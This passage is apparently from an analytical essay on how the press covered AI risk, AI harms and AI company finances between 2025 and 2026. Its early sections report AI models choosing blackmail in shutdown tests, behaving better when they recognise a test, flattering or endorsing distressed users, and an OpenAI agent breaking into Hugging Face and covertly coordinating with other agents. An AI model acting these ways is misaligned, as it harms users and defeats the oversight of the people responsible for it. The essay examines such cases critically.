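Headlines varied in how much of this they kept. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* included the most important word, "test". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described an ability, which is a fair summary of what a test can show. The Decoder wrote that the model had "blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced". Ynet's *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* strayed furthest from the record, since the engineer was a character in a made-up company and nobody at Anthropic was threatened. The last two articles described the simulation in the text, but most people who see a headline don't open the article.

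A month later Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail in 96% of runs of one scenario, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers changed the wording slightly. The researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives, for instance by implying that honest appeals had already failed. "We forced models into binary choices between failure and harm," they wrote, in a passage that Fortune (2025) quoted. When nothing threatened the model and its instructions didn't clash with the company's plans, the behavior disappeared. Anthropic wrote that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them, and that it knew of no case of this behavior in real use.

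The 96% is like a crash test result. A crash test is useful because it shows what happens to a car that hits a wall at a given speed, but it doesn't show how often cars hit walls. A reader who took 96% as the chance that Claude would blackmail an employer misunderstood the figure. No study in 2025 had measured that chance, because doing so would take records of what models do at work.

Critics also complained that Anthropic was advertising. Futurism's *Blame Game* argued that the more threatening a problem the industry can produce, the sooner it can sell a solution. Willison (2026) lends this some support by quoting a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". That aim explains why the scenario read like a thriller, and it gives reporters good reason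 to treat the drama with care. It doesn't make the result false, since rival companies' models behaved the same way and Anthropic released its code for others to rerun. Futurism also repeated the central mistake of the hype it was attacking when it described the model as "blackmailing a human user".

The follow-up got less attention. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind this, which included training the models on stories in which fictional AI characters face similar pressure, choose differently and explain their reasons.

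Anyone who still writes that Claude blackmails people to avoid being shut down is describing a model from early 2025. But a later model's score of zero on the same well-known test is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the model may behave well as a result of recognizing the scenario. In the June 2025 study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real. A headline announcing that Anthropic had solved the problem would therefore exaggerate the progress, just as the 2025 headlines that left out the test setting exaggerated the danger.

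### Chatbots, suicide and delusions

The next cases involve real users rather than staged scenarios. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking instead of interrupting it. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, some over deaths and others over delusions. The New York Times had already reported in June 2025 on people drawn into elaborate false beliefs by long conversations with ChatGPT.

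A lawsuit gives one side's account, and reporters sometimes presented allegations as findings. But these complaints quoted transcripts, which are unusually good evidence of what a chatbot wrote. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both that and the family's account could be true, because the conversation was long. On the day the suit became public, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. That April, it had also withdrawn a ChatGPT update within days of its release because the update made the chatbot flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The evidence at the time supported stories that said chatbots could respond badly to people in distress.

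How common this is, and whether chatbots cause it, are much harder to establish. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of its users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the percentages come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many headlines led with the figure of over a million. The arithmetic was correct and based on OpenAI's own estimates, which the company published with a warning that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

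But the number includes everyone who was in distress and used ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused the distress. To estimate how many cases it caused, a reporter needs a base rate, meaning how common the problem is among similar people anyway. In American government surveys, about 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had five or six bad weeks in the year and told a chatbot about it each time, the weekly figure would be about 0.15%, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The comparison is crude, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many people in crisis tell nobody, so it shows only that 0.15% isn't obviously high.

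The same reasoning applies to deaths. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, 800 million people would suffer about 72,000 such deaths a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people will have talked to ChatGPT shortly before, so a growing list of cases is to be expected with a product this widely used. The list doesn't show that the product is harmless, either. If chatbots raised the risk by just 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, a serious harm but far too small to stand out in national statistics. Chatbots could also prevent deaths, but the news seldom covers cases like a teenager whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend.

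Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark later searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. They regarded this as an undercount because clinicians hadn't been asking patients about chatbots, but the records couldn't prove that the chatbot was the cause. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a far-fetched theory. The researchers could assess only the potential for distortion because they could read what Claude had written but couldn't tell what the user went on to believe.

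These findings support the individual stories better than they support the phrase "AI psychosis", which suggests a new disease spreading through the population. The Danish cases look more like an existing illness made worse, and a chatbot that agrees with everything could plausibly do that. Dismissing the stories as a moral panic would also be a mistake, because even a small rate like 1 in 1,300 adds up over the very large number of conversations people have with chatbots.

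Base rates can help show whether chatbots have made suicide more common, but not whether a company should have prevented a particular reply to a particular 16-year-old. Courts decide the second kind of question case by case, and a story about one transcript can be accurate without any statistics. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025 and agreed to settle the Florida case and several others early in 2026. A settlement doesn't establish fault, but it does suggest that the company faced legal risk as well as bad press.

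### Hugging Face

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no AI system turning on its operators outside a test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face. This was not quite a case of a model turning on its operators, but it was much closer to one than a test with a staged email account. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the agent had also turned an internal system into a message board to communicate with other agents.

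The basic story held up because it came from OpenAI itself, and the admission invited lawsuits and investigations. It is hard to see what OpenAI gained from telling lawmakers that it had lost control of a model that then attacked another organization, although companies do sometimes benefit from sounding dangerous. The break-in was not an isolated incident. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

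The industry podcasts were the most likely to play down the break-in. Dwarkesh Patel was more interested in the technique, and compared the agent's improvised message board to the army that Philip II of Macedon built for his son Alexander. An outsider could reasonably find that a strange response. But a program can get past its controls while pursuing a task without wanting to survive or hating anyone, and a story that attributed those motives to the agent would have gone beyond what OpenAI disclosed.

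### Jacob Coxon and the end of the world

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. In a post quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, he said that those developing AI "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity "by the end of the decade". This was one of the biggest stories in America for about two weeks.

The Daily Wire, on the right, complained that The Wall Street Journal, which had the exclusive, didn't mention until the tenth paragraph that Coxon was new to the company. The Daily Wire also asserted that he had clearly joined planning to quit, citing only the timing as evidence. Bode, on the left, noted that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and argued that he had provided "zero evidence" for his warning. Bode thought the coverage let news outlets chase clicks without challenging wealth and power. His earlier post, *Selling You The End Of The World*, objected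 to reports that Anthropic was calling for a pause before humanity lost control of AI. It said the company's own post was mostly about software that can now build other software.

The complaint about the tenth paragraph is fair. How long a source worked somewhere affects how much he can know about it, so reporters should state it near the top of a story built on one resignation. But the length of Coxon's employment matters more for some of his claims than for others. After four months, he had limited knowledge of how Anthropic makes decisions. His most quoted sentence was about what people in the field believe, which reporters could check by asking them.

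Some people who knew the subject well backed up the warnings about AI, and they were speaking for themselves. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. In October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged researchers who care about safety to leave the leading companies, which the scare was supposedly helping. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture broken.

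Their agreement shows that Coxon described a view that people in the field do hold, though not everyone, but it doesn't show that the view is correct. A 10% estimate is a judgment about something that has never happened, so there is no base rate to compare it with, and no record will confirm or refute it within a news cycle. Hubinger's estimate also covers ten years, while "by the end of the decade" leaves little more than three.

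Bode's rebuttal is also inaccurate in places. He accused reporters of claiming that software was now as aware as a person and about to wipe out humanity, and he said Coxon believed it had become sentient. Coxon's widely quoted sentence doesn't mention sentience, and the usual arguments about extinction don't depend on it, since a system could do terrible damage without feeling anything. Bode also wrote on September 24 that nobody was slowing down. OpenAI later said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Bode's statement was therefore wrong when he published it, though the pause was short and he may have had no way of knowing about it.

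Bonilla made a more useful distinction when he compared the evening newscasts and preferred CBS because it let viewers decide for themselves. A newscast would have been accurate, however frightening, if it reported the resignation, said how long Coxon had worked there, and explained that some prominent researchers share his fear and others reject it. It would have exaggerated if it presented the resignation as new evidence that extinction was near, because Coxon had disclosed what he believed and had not reported a discovery. The critics who called the fear baseless understated how many experts hold it.

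Hubinger's position was the hardest to fit into a headline because he gave the 10% figure but also judged current models to be low-risk. Readers who saw only one of these would have wrongly concluded either that Anthropic's safety lead wasn't worried or that Claude was an immediate threat to their lives.

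## Checking stories about money against the record

Reporters should be able to check claims about money more easily than claims of a 10% chance of extinction, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts. But OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic made its accounts public only in the autumn of 2026. Until then, journalists relied on leaks, surveys and the opinions of investors. The best-known number of the period came from a report whose authors had not released their data by early 2026.

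### The 95% report

In *MIT report*, published in Fortune's newsletter for finance executives on August 18, 2025, Estrada (2025) wrote that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a trial a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a tool. The story came out eleven days after GPT-5's release, when other outlets were already asking whether AI progress had stalled.

Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote the report, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), for Project NANDA, a group then based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

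Their main chart followed "task-specific" tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as analyzing contracts. Of the organizations studied, 60% had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one to use. The 5% is a share of all the organizations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the success rate among those that ran a pilot was 5 out of 20, or 25%.

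Fortune repeated a mistake from Challapally and colleagues' own summary, which said that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" and that only 5% of pilots were earning millions. Neither statement matches the chart, which also showed that 50% of organizations had piloted general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and 40% had adopted them. Staff at more than 90% of the companies were using personal AI tools for work. Challapally and colleagues set these uses aside because they thought chatbots mostly made individuals more productive and did little for profits.

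Challapally and colleagues also defined success in more than one way. Beneath the chart, they counted a tool as successful if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity, profit or both. The appendix required measurable targets, with returns measured six months after the pilot. Since the research ended in June 2025, only pilots that finished by about December 2024 could have met the second definition. Large companies were taking nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, and the researchers conceded that six months might be too short.

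Wiblin calls this an extremely high bar and concludes that a quarter of custom AI tools rapidly turn a profit. That overcorrects, because under the chart's definition a user's comment that a tool had made the work much faster could meet the bar, whether or not the company earned anything from it.

The sample is too small to support either number. If the chart rests on the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, about ten organizations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. *How "95%" escaped into the world* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, made a similar calculation for the headline figure and got a range of 86.5% to 100%. When its author asked MIT about the report, the university's head of media relations called it "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work".

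Estrada wrote in Fortune that the research for the MIT report included 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report. Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues* repeated both figures and relied on Fortune for the findings. Fudzilla's *Tech investors run scared after MIT says most AI projects are useless* attributed to MIT a claim nobody there had made. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) at least kept to the report's own claim about organizations. According to Wiblin, people who followed the link to the report found a form asking for their personal details. An MIT web page did host the report from August 18, so a persistent reporter might have found it, but many seem to have written their stories without it.

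Fortune's own AI editor, Kahn (2025), noted a possible conflict of interest in the report. He wrote in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that NANDA might gain from a finding that current AI tools fail and that better agents would fix them, though he saw no sign that this had skewed the results. Wiblin was harsher, because all four of the report's authors were developing or selling agent technology and the report recommended NANDA by name. The coverage was therefore both hostile to AI and credulous toward people in the AI business.

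The claim that "95% of pilots are failing" was a distortion, judging by the evidence available that week, but that doesn't mean corporate AI was paying off. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote a post calling on the authors to release their data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025). In the same post, copied in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, he added that there were good reasons to wonder whether returns would justify the investment.

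Readers also needed something to compare the number with. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that about 95% of difficult corporate software projects fail anyway, itself a bold claim. Kahn found a better comparison in a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, which did not prompt a stock sell-off even though it reported that 88% of AI pilots never reached production.

Ten weeks later, Wharton researchers published a survey with the opposite message. Three in four business leaders reported positive returns on their AI investments, according to *Enterprise AI adoption grows as leaders demand measurable returns*. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, described how people shared whichever of the two reports suited them. The Wharton figure is probably too high, since many of the leaders were judging spending they had approved themselves.

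### One bad day for technology shares

The report became famous partly because people thought it had moved the stock market. On August 19 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.4%. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 3.5%, and the software company Palantir lost 9.4%, according to Fortune's *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (2025).

Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, blamed the fall in tech stocks only partly on the MIT report. A few days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared the enthusiasm for AI to the dot-com bubble of the 1990s, when the share prices of internet companies soared and then collapsed. The website Allwork.Space ran the same story under the headline *Investors Dump Tech Stock As MIT Report Shows AI Failing* (2025), which left Altman out. A strategist at the bank UBS called the report one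 possible contributor, but Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* said the larger factor might be that the shares had become too expensive.

A reporter can see that prices fell after a story appeared but usually has to guess why. The fall was also fairly ordinary, since the Nasdaq had dropped more on August 1. Over the month, the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, slipped 0.16% while the broader S&P 500 rose 3.56%, according to Fortune's *Tech stocks head south* (2025). Investors had cooled a little on technology companies, but the AI boom did not end that week.

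### Anthropic opens its books

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared to go public. Third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, noted that this was more than the company had taken in during the first half of the year. Few people who thought in 2025 that businesses saw no value in AI would have predicted this growth.

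The rest of the filing was less flattering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

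The operating loss is what the company lost by running its business. The net loss, which also includes everything else, was $23.3 billion, about 40 times as large. Most of the difference came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company's value rises, the shares it may have to hand over become more valuable, and it records the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash.

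Anthropic had also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, less than the $70 billion due in the first year, so it has to keep growing quickly or keep raising money.

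Reporters chose very different headlines for the same filing, none of them false. Kitson mentioned only the revenue, EconoTimes put the commitments first, and Nolan mentioned only the slowdown and the costs. Deutscher's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026), on the trade site SiliconANGLE, gave one good fact and one bad one, as the AP's headline did.

The AP's article is the most likely to mislead. It reported that Anthropic "lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion" in the quarter and mentioned the accounting charge only for the first nine months of the year. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic spends well over two dollars for every dollar it takes in, when the operating figures imply about $1.03. Including the operating loss, which the article left out, would have prevented this misunderstanding.

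On November 19 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, but fell below $83 within a week. In early December Thomas Terrats asked in Fortune whether the offering had been a boom or a bust. By December 4 the shares were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

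Correct numbers from those weeks could have supported either a story that Anthropic was thriving or a story that it was in trouble. Revenue shows how much customers pay, and operating profit or loss shows whether that covers the cost of serving them and developing new models. Valuation, the price of all the shares together, depends mostly on profits that investors expect years from now. A daily change in the share price shows only that those expectations have shifted. Anthropic's share price rose from below $83 to about $120 in less than two weeks, although the company published no new quarterly results in that time.

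### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI doesn't have to publish accounts, so the public learns about its finances in pieces. In early December 2026 The Wall Street Journal, whose parent company licenses content to OpenAI, cited anonymous sources who said OpenAI's growth had stopped. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. Forlini (2026) added in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash during the year.

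Annualized revenue is a month's or quarter's revenue, or sometimes a day's, scaled up to a full year. It has no standard definition, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. It can also be much higher than what a company has earned. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. That puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, or $40 billion over a year. The $50 billion figure is higher because revenue was growing during the quarter.

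"Stagnating" is a fair word for two flat months, especially since OpenAI had expected much more. In October, according to Huxiu, it was forecasting annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. But the flat months followed a long climb. In August 2025, OpenAI's finance chief said the company had just had its first month with $1 billion in revenue, which is $12 billion annualized. The December figure is about four times that.

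Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, covered the same news for Futurism and made it sound worse. He called OpenAI's revenue projections "declining", although his own article said they had stayed about the same. His claims about costs were better supported. He reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, or about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, compared with three cents at Anthropic. Unlike Forlini, he did not mention that OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which matters a great deal to whether the company is in danger.

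Reporters were again tempted to find a single cause for falls in other companies' share prices. On December 4 Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Forlini attributed part of this to the OpenAI news but also mentioned that Nvidia's chief executive had faced a Senate committee the day before.

These examples don't show that business reporters are reliably better at covering AI companies' finances than general or technology reporters. Forlini handled the OpenAI story more carefully than Landymore, and Nolan explained Anthropic's losses better than the AP. But Fortune also published the headline that misled people about corporate pilots, and three days later its AI editor repeated the wrong sample size in an article correcting investors' reading of the report. Business reporters probably understand accounts better, but that helps less with a survey whose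 data they can't see. A proper comparison would check hundreds of articles about the same filings for the same few facts.

### Bubble forecasts

A bubble is a period in which investors pay far more for something than its future earnings can justify. In July 2025 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that the AI boom could surpass the internet bubble because the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the top ten had been in the 1990s. Tech.co thought the 95% report could be a sign that the "AI hype bubble" was near a tipping point. Kahn also believed AI shares were in a bubble, because investors were looking for reasons to sell. Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, disagreed and told clients that these were still "the early days of the AI revolution".

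Forecasts that a company will run out of money are more specific. In January 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in a New York Times opinion essay that OpenAI would run out of money within about 18 months. He didn't think its failure would discredit AI itself.

| Date | Forecast | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Slok: the AI boom could surpass the 1990s internet bubble | No comparable crash; investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026 |
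| August 2025 | Tech.co: the AI "hype bubble" may be near a tipping point | Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and OpenAI's annualized revenue about fourfold |
| August 2025 | Ives: these are still the early days | Revenue growth fits, but he gave no figure or date |
| January 2026 | Mallaby: OpenAI will run out of money within about 18 months | Still operating, with a reported $130 billion; the deadline is July 2027 |
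| October 2026 | OpenAI: annualized revenue of $70 billion or more by year-end | About $50 billion at the end of November |

The table makes the pessimists look worse than they deserve, because a bubble can last for years. In December 1996 Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The Nasdaq nearly quadrupled over the next three years or so, but by October 2002 it had fallen below its level on the day he spoke. A columnist's verdict on his concern could therefore have changed from wrong to right between 1999 and 2002.

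Fast-growing revenue doesn't refute a bubble forecast either. Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI would certainly change the world, but that some people were "confusing that with the investments being successful". Amazon's sales were growing in 2000, and its shares still lost more than 90% of their value. Anthropic's revenue shows that businesses want its products, which is strong evidence against the claim that AI is useless to them, but it doesn't show that the company is worth $1.75 trillion.

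A forecast that names no date, price or size of fall can't be proved wrong. Someone who has been predicting a crash since 2025 can answer that it hasn't come yet, and Ives could say after a crash that it was still early. Slok's argument that shares are overvalued can be tested, but only by waiting to see what the companies earn. His view would have been much easier to judge if he had predicted, for example, that the Nasdaq 100 would lose half its value before the end of 2027.

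OpenAI's own forecast gave a number and a date, but it looks likely to fail because revenue would have to rise 40% in December to meet it. Mallaby's forecast has a deadline, though "run out of money" needs defining. If OpenAI raised funds at a much lower valuation, or a larger company bought it to keep it going, he and his critics could both claim they were right. The reported $130 billion would cover about three years at the current rate of spending if all of it is cash, but Forlini's source didn't say it was.

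## What the public believes and where it gets its beliefs

A misleading story about OpenAI's finances does little harm if nobody believes it. Surveys can show what people believe, but they measure three different things: how people feel about AI, what they think it can do, and what they think of how others describe it. Critics of the press often treat answers about feelings as evidence of what people know, but someone who thinks AI is useless and someone who expects it to take their job may both say they dislike it.

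### Whether people think others exaggerate AI

In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked most directly whether people think AI is described accurately. They surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, and asked them to consider everything they had heard or read about AI. Of these adults, 36% said others had made AI a smaller deal than it really is, 21% said a bigger deal, and 36% said the descriptions were about right. Another 5% had heard nothing about AI.

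Only about a fifth of the public that summer agreed with critics who say the press hypes AI. But the question covered advertisements, social media, podcasts and conversations at work as well as news, so it can't show what people thought of journalists. It also didn't distinguish between playing down AI's benefits and playing down its dangers. In the same survey, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high, and only 25% rated the benefits as high. Many of the 36% who said others play AI down probably meant that others understate the dangers, which is the opposite of what technology investors complain about. A better survey would name newspapers and television and have separate questions on whether they exaggerate the benefits and whether they exaggerate the dangers.

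### Concern and excitement

Pew has also asked Americans almost every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It swaps the order of the first two answers so that neither gains from always coming first (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest figures, from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, are in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

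| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 18 to 29 | More concerned, ages 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the overall rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous and the number of AI stories multiplied. The share of people who were concerned then stayed at about half. By CARMA's count, the negative share of AI coverage worldwide more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. American concern rose by two points over roughly the same period, within the surveys' margin of error.

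Average concern has stayed steady, but the trend differs greatly by age. Concern has risen 16 points since 2024 among people under 30 and fallen 12 points since 2023 among people aged 50 to 64. If harsher coverage were the main cause, it would have had to raise concern in the younger group while lowering it in the older one. That could happen if the two groups followed very different news, but people who complain about "the press" don't usually make that distinction. All these figures predate the September 2026 stories about extinction.

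*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a second Pew survey, conducted in February 2026, found that 40% of 5,119 adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Of all respondents, 49% used chatbots.

### Optimism and knowledge

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the American public. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care.

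These numbers were already old when Stanford HAI published them. They come from Pew surveys of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. Stanford HAI also wrote that 64% of Americans "expect" AI to lead to fewer jobs, but that figure dates from August 2024 too. McClain and Park found that it had reached 71% by June 2026.

The gap between the experts' views and the public's is a poor measure of how badly the public has misunderstood AI. The experts were people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. They know how the systems work, but most have no special knowledge of hospitals or labor markets 20 years from now, and their careers depend on the field doing well. Few people in either group expected AI to improve elections, the news or personal relationships. Even on employment, 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs and only 19% expected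 more. A technology can improve people's jobs and also reduce the number of them, so an expert who welcomes better jobs and a cashier who fears there will be fewer may agree about what AI will be able to do.

The size of the gap also depends on the question. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* compared the 10% of Americans who felt more excited than concerned with the 56% of experts who expected AI to be good for the country. The two figures come from different questions, and the first leaves out the 38% of Americans who felt equally excited and concerned. The closest match for the experts' 56% is the 16% in Gottfried and colleagues' survey, which still leaves a wide gap of 40 points, compared with the 46 the article implied.

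A newer survey found a much smaller gap between experts and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that Pew let people say the good and bad effects would be equal, and 31% did. The institute's public panel also consists largely of people who had been keen participants in earlier research, though the institute weights their answers to make the panel resemble the country.

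### What people think AI can do

The institute's panel is more useful for studying beliefs about capability, because its forecasts can be checked later. The public, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. This is a harder test than METR's usual time horizon, which requires success only half the time. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

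When the survey began, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half at that standard. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from there. If the 80% figure grew as fast as the 50% figure, which METR says has been doubling every 3.6 months, models passed eight hours around October 2026. Even if it doubled only once a year, they would pass eight hours in 2027. The public's forecast therefore looks about a decade too late, though METR's change to harder tasks makes the exact error difficult to measure.

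The experts and superforecasters look too cautious as well. All three groups expected the record at the end of 2026 to be between 3 and 3.5 hours, and Mythos reached that range with more than seven months left. The public's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, double the figure in April, yet it expected the record to take more than ten further years to reach eight hours. Even at a constant pace, the record would get there by about 2029. Many respondents probably had no settled view about software tasks and were guessing.

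The pattern extends beyond programming. Stanford HAI reports that, in the institute's forecasts about AI's abilities, the public and the experts agreed only 9% of the time, and where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress. By 2030 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours, compared with the public's 10%. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%. That must be a misprint, because the same chapter says that only the top quarter of experts went above 30%. A reporter who copied it would make the experts' forecast eight times the public's instead of less than twice.)

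The public did better than the experts on one question. It gave a higher probability that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

Some of the panel's questions are hard to interpret. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misunderstood a long question about scenarios for AI progress, which mixed their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about how the panel would judge it. The institute changed the wording of its document but said its main findings stood. The eight-hour question avoids this problem because it refers to METR's measurements.

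On the whole, these forecasts support Kelsey Piper's belief that the public underestimates AI. They don't show that newspapers are to blame, since the experts also underestimated it, and few experts rely on newspapers to learn what a model can do. The forecasts also concern the future, and none of these surveys tested whether people know what today's chatbots can do.

### Heavy users and everyone else

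People who use AI heavily ought to know more about it, and their views differ from those of the general public. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) describes a May 2026 Morning Consult poll in which 18% of adults used AI several times a day. On AI regulation, adults overall trusted the judgment of their member of Congress over that of an AI company's chief executive by 34% to 26%, while these heavy users preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. In the previous week, 58% of heavy users had acted on AI's advice without checking it, compared with about a quarter of all adults. Yet 34% of heavy users said they always check its answers, compared with 15% of all adults.

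The last two findings can both be true. They may describe different people, and someone who asks a chatbot 50 questions a week has more chances to skip a check than someone who asks two. Neither finding shows whether heavy users judge AI's abilities correctly. The poll compares heavy users with all adults, including the heavy users themselves, instead of with the third of Americans who had never used a chatbot. People who already trusted AI were also more likely to become heavy users.

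The network describes itself as a bipartisan forum for people from government, business, civil society, the media and universities. It released the poll on the day of its gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and offered the full results only to accredited journalists. The main finding, that familiarity goes with trust, suits those sponsors, and other researchers would need the detailed tables to check it.

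Gottfried and colleagues asked people who never use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

### Following Dutch news readers

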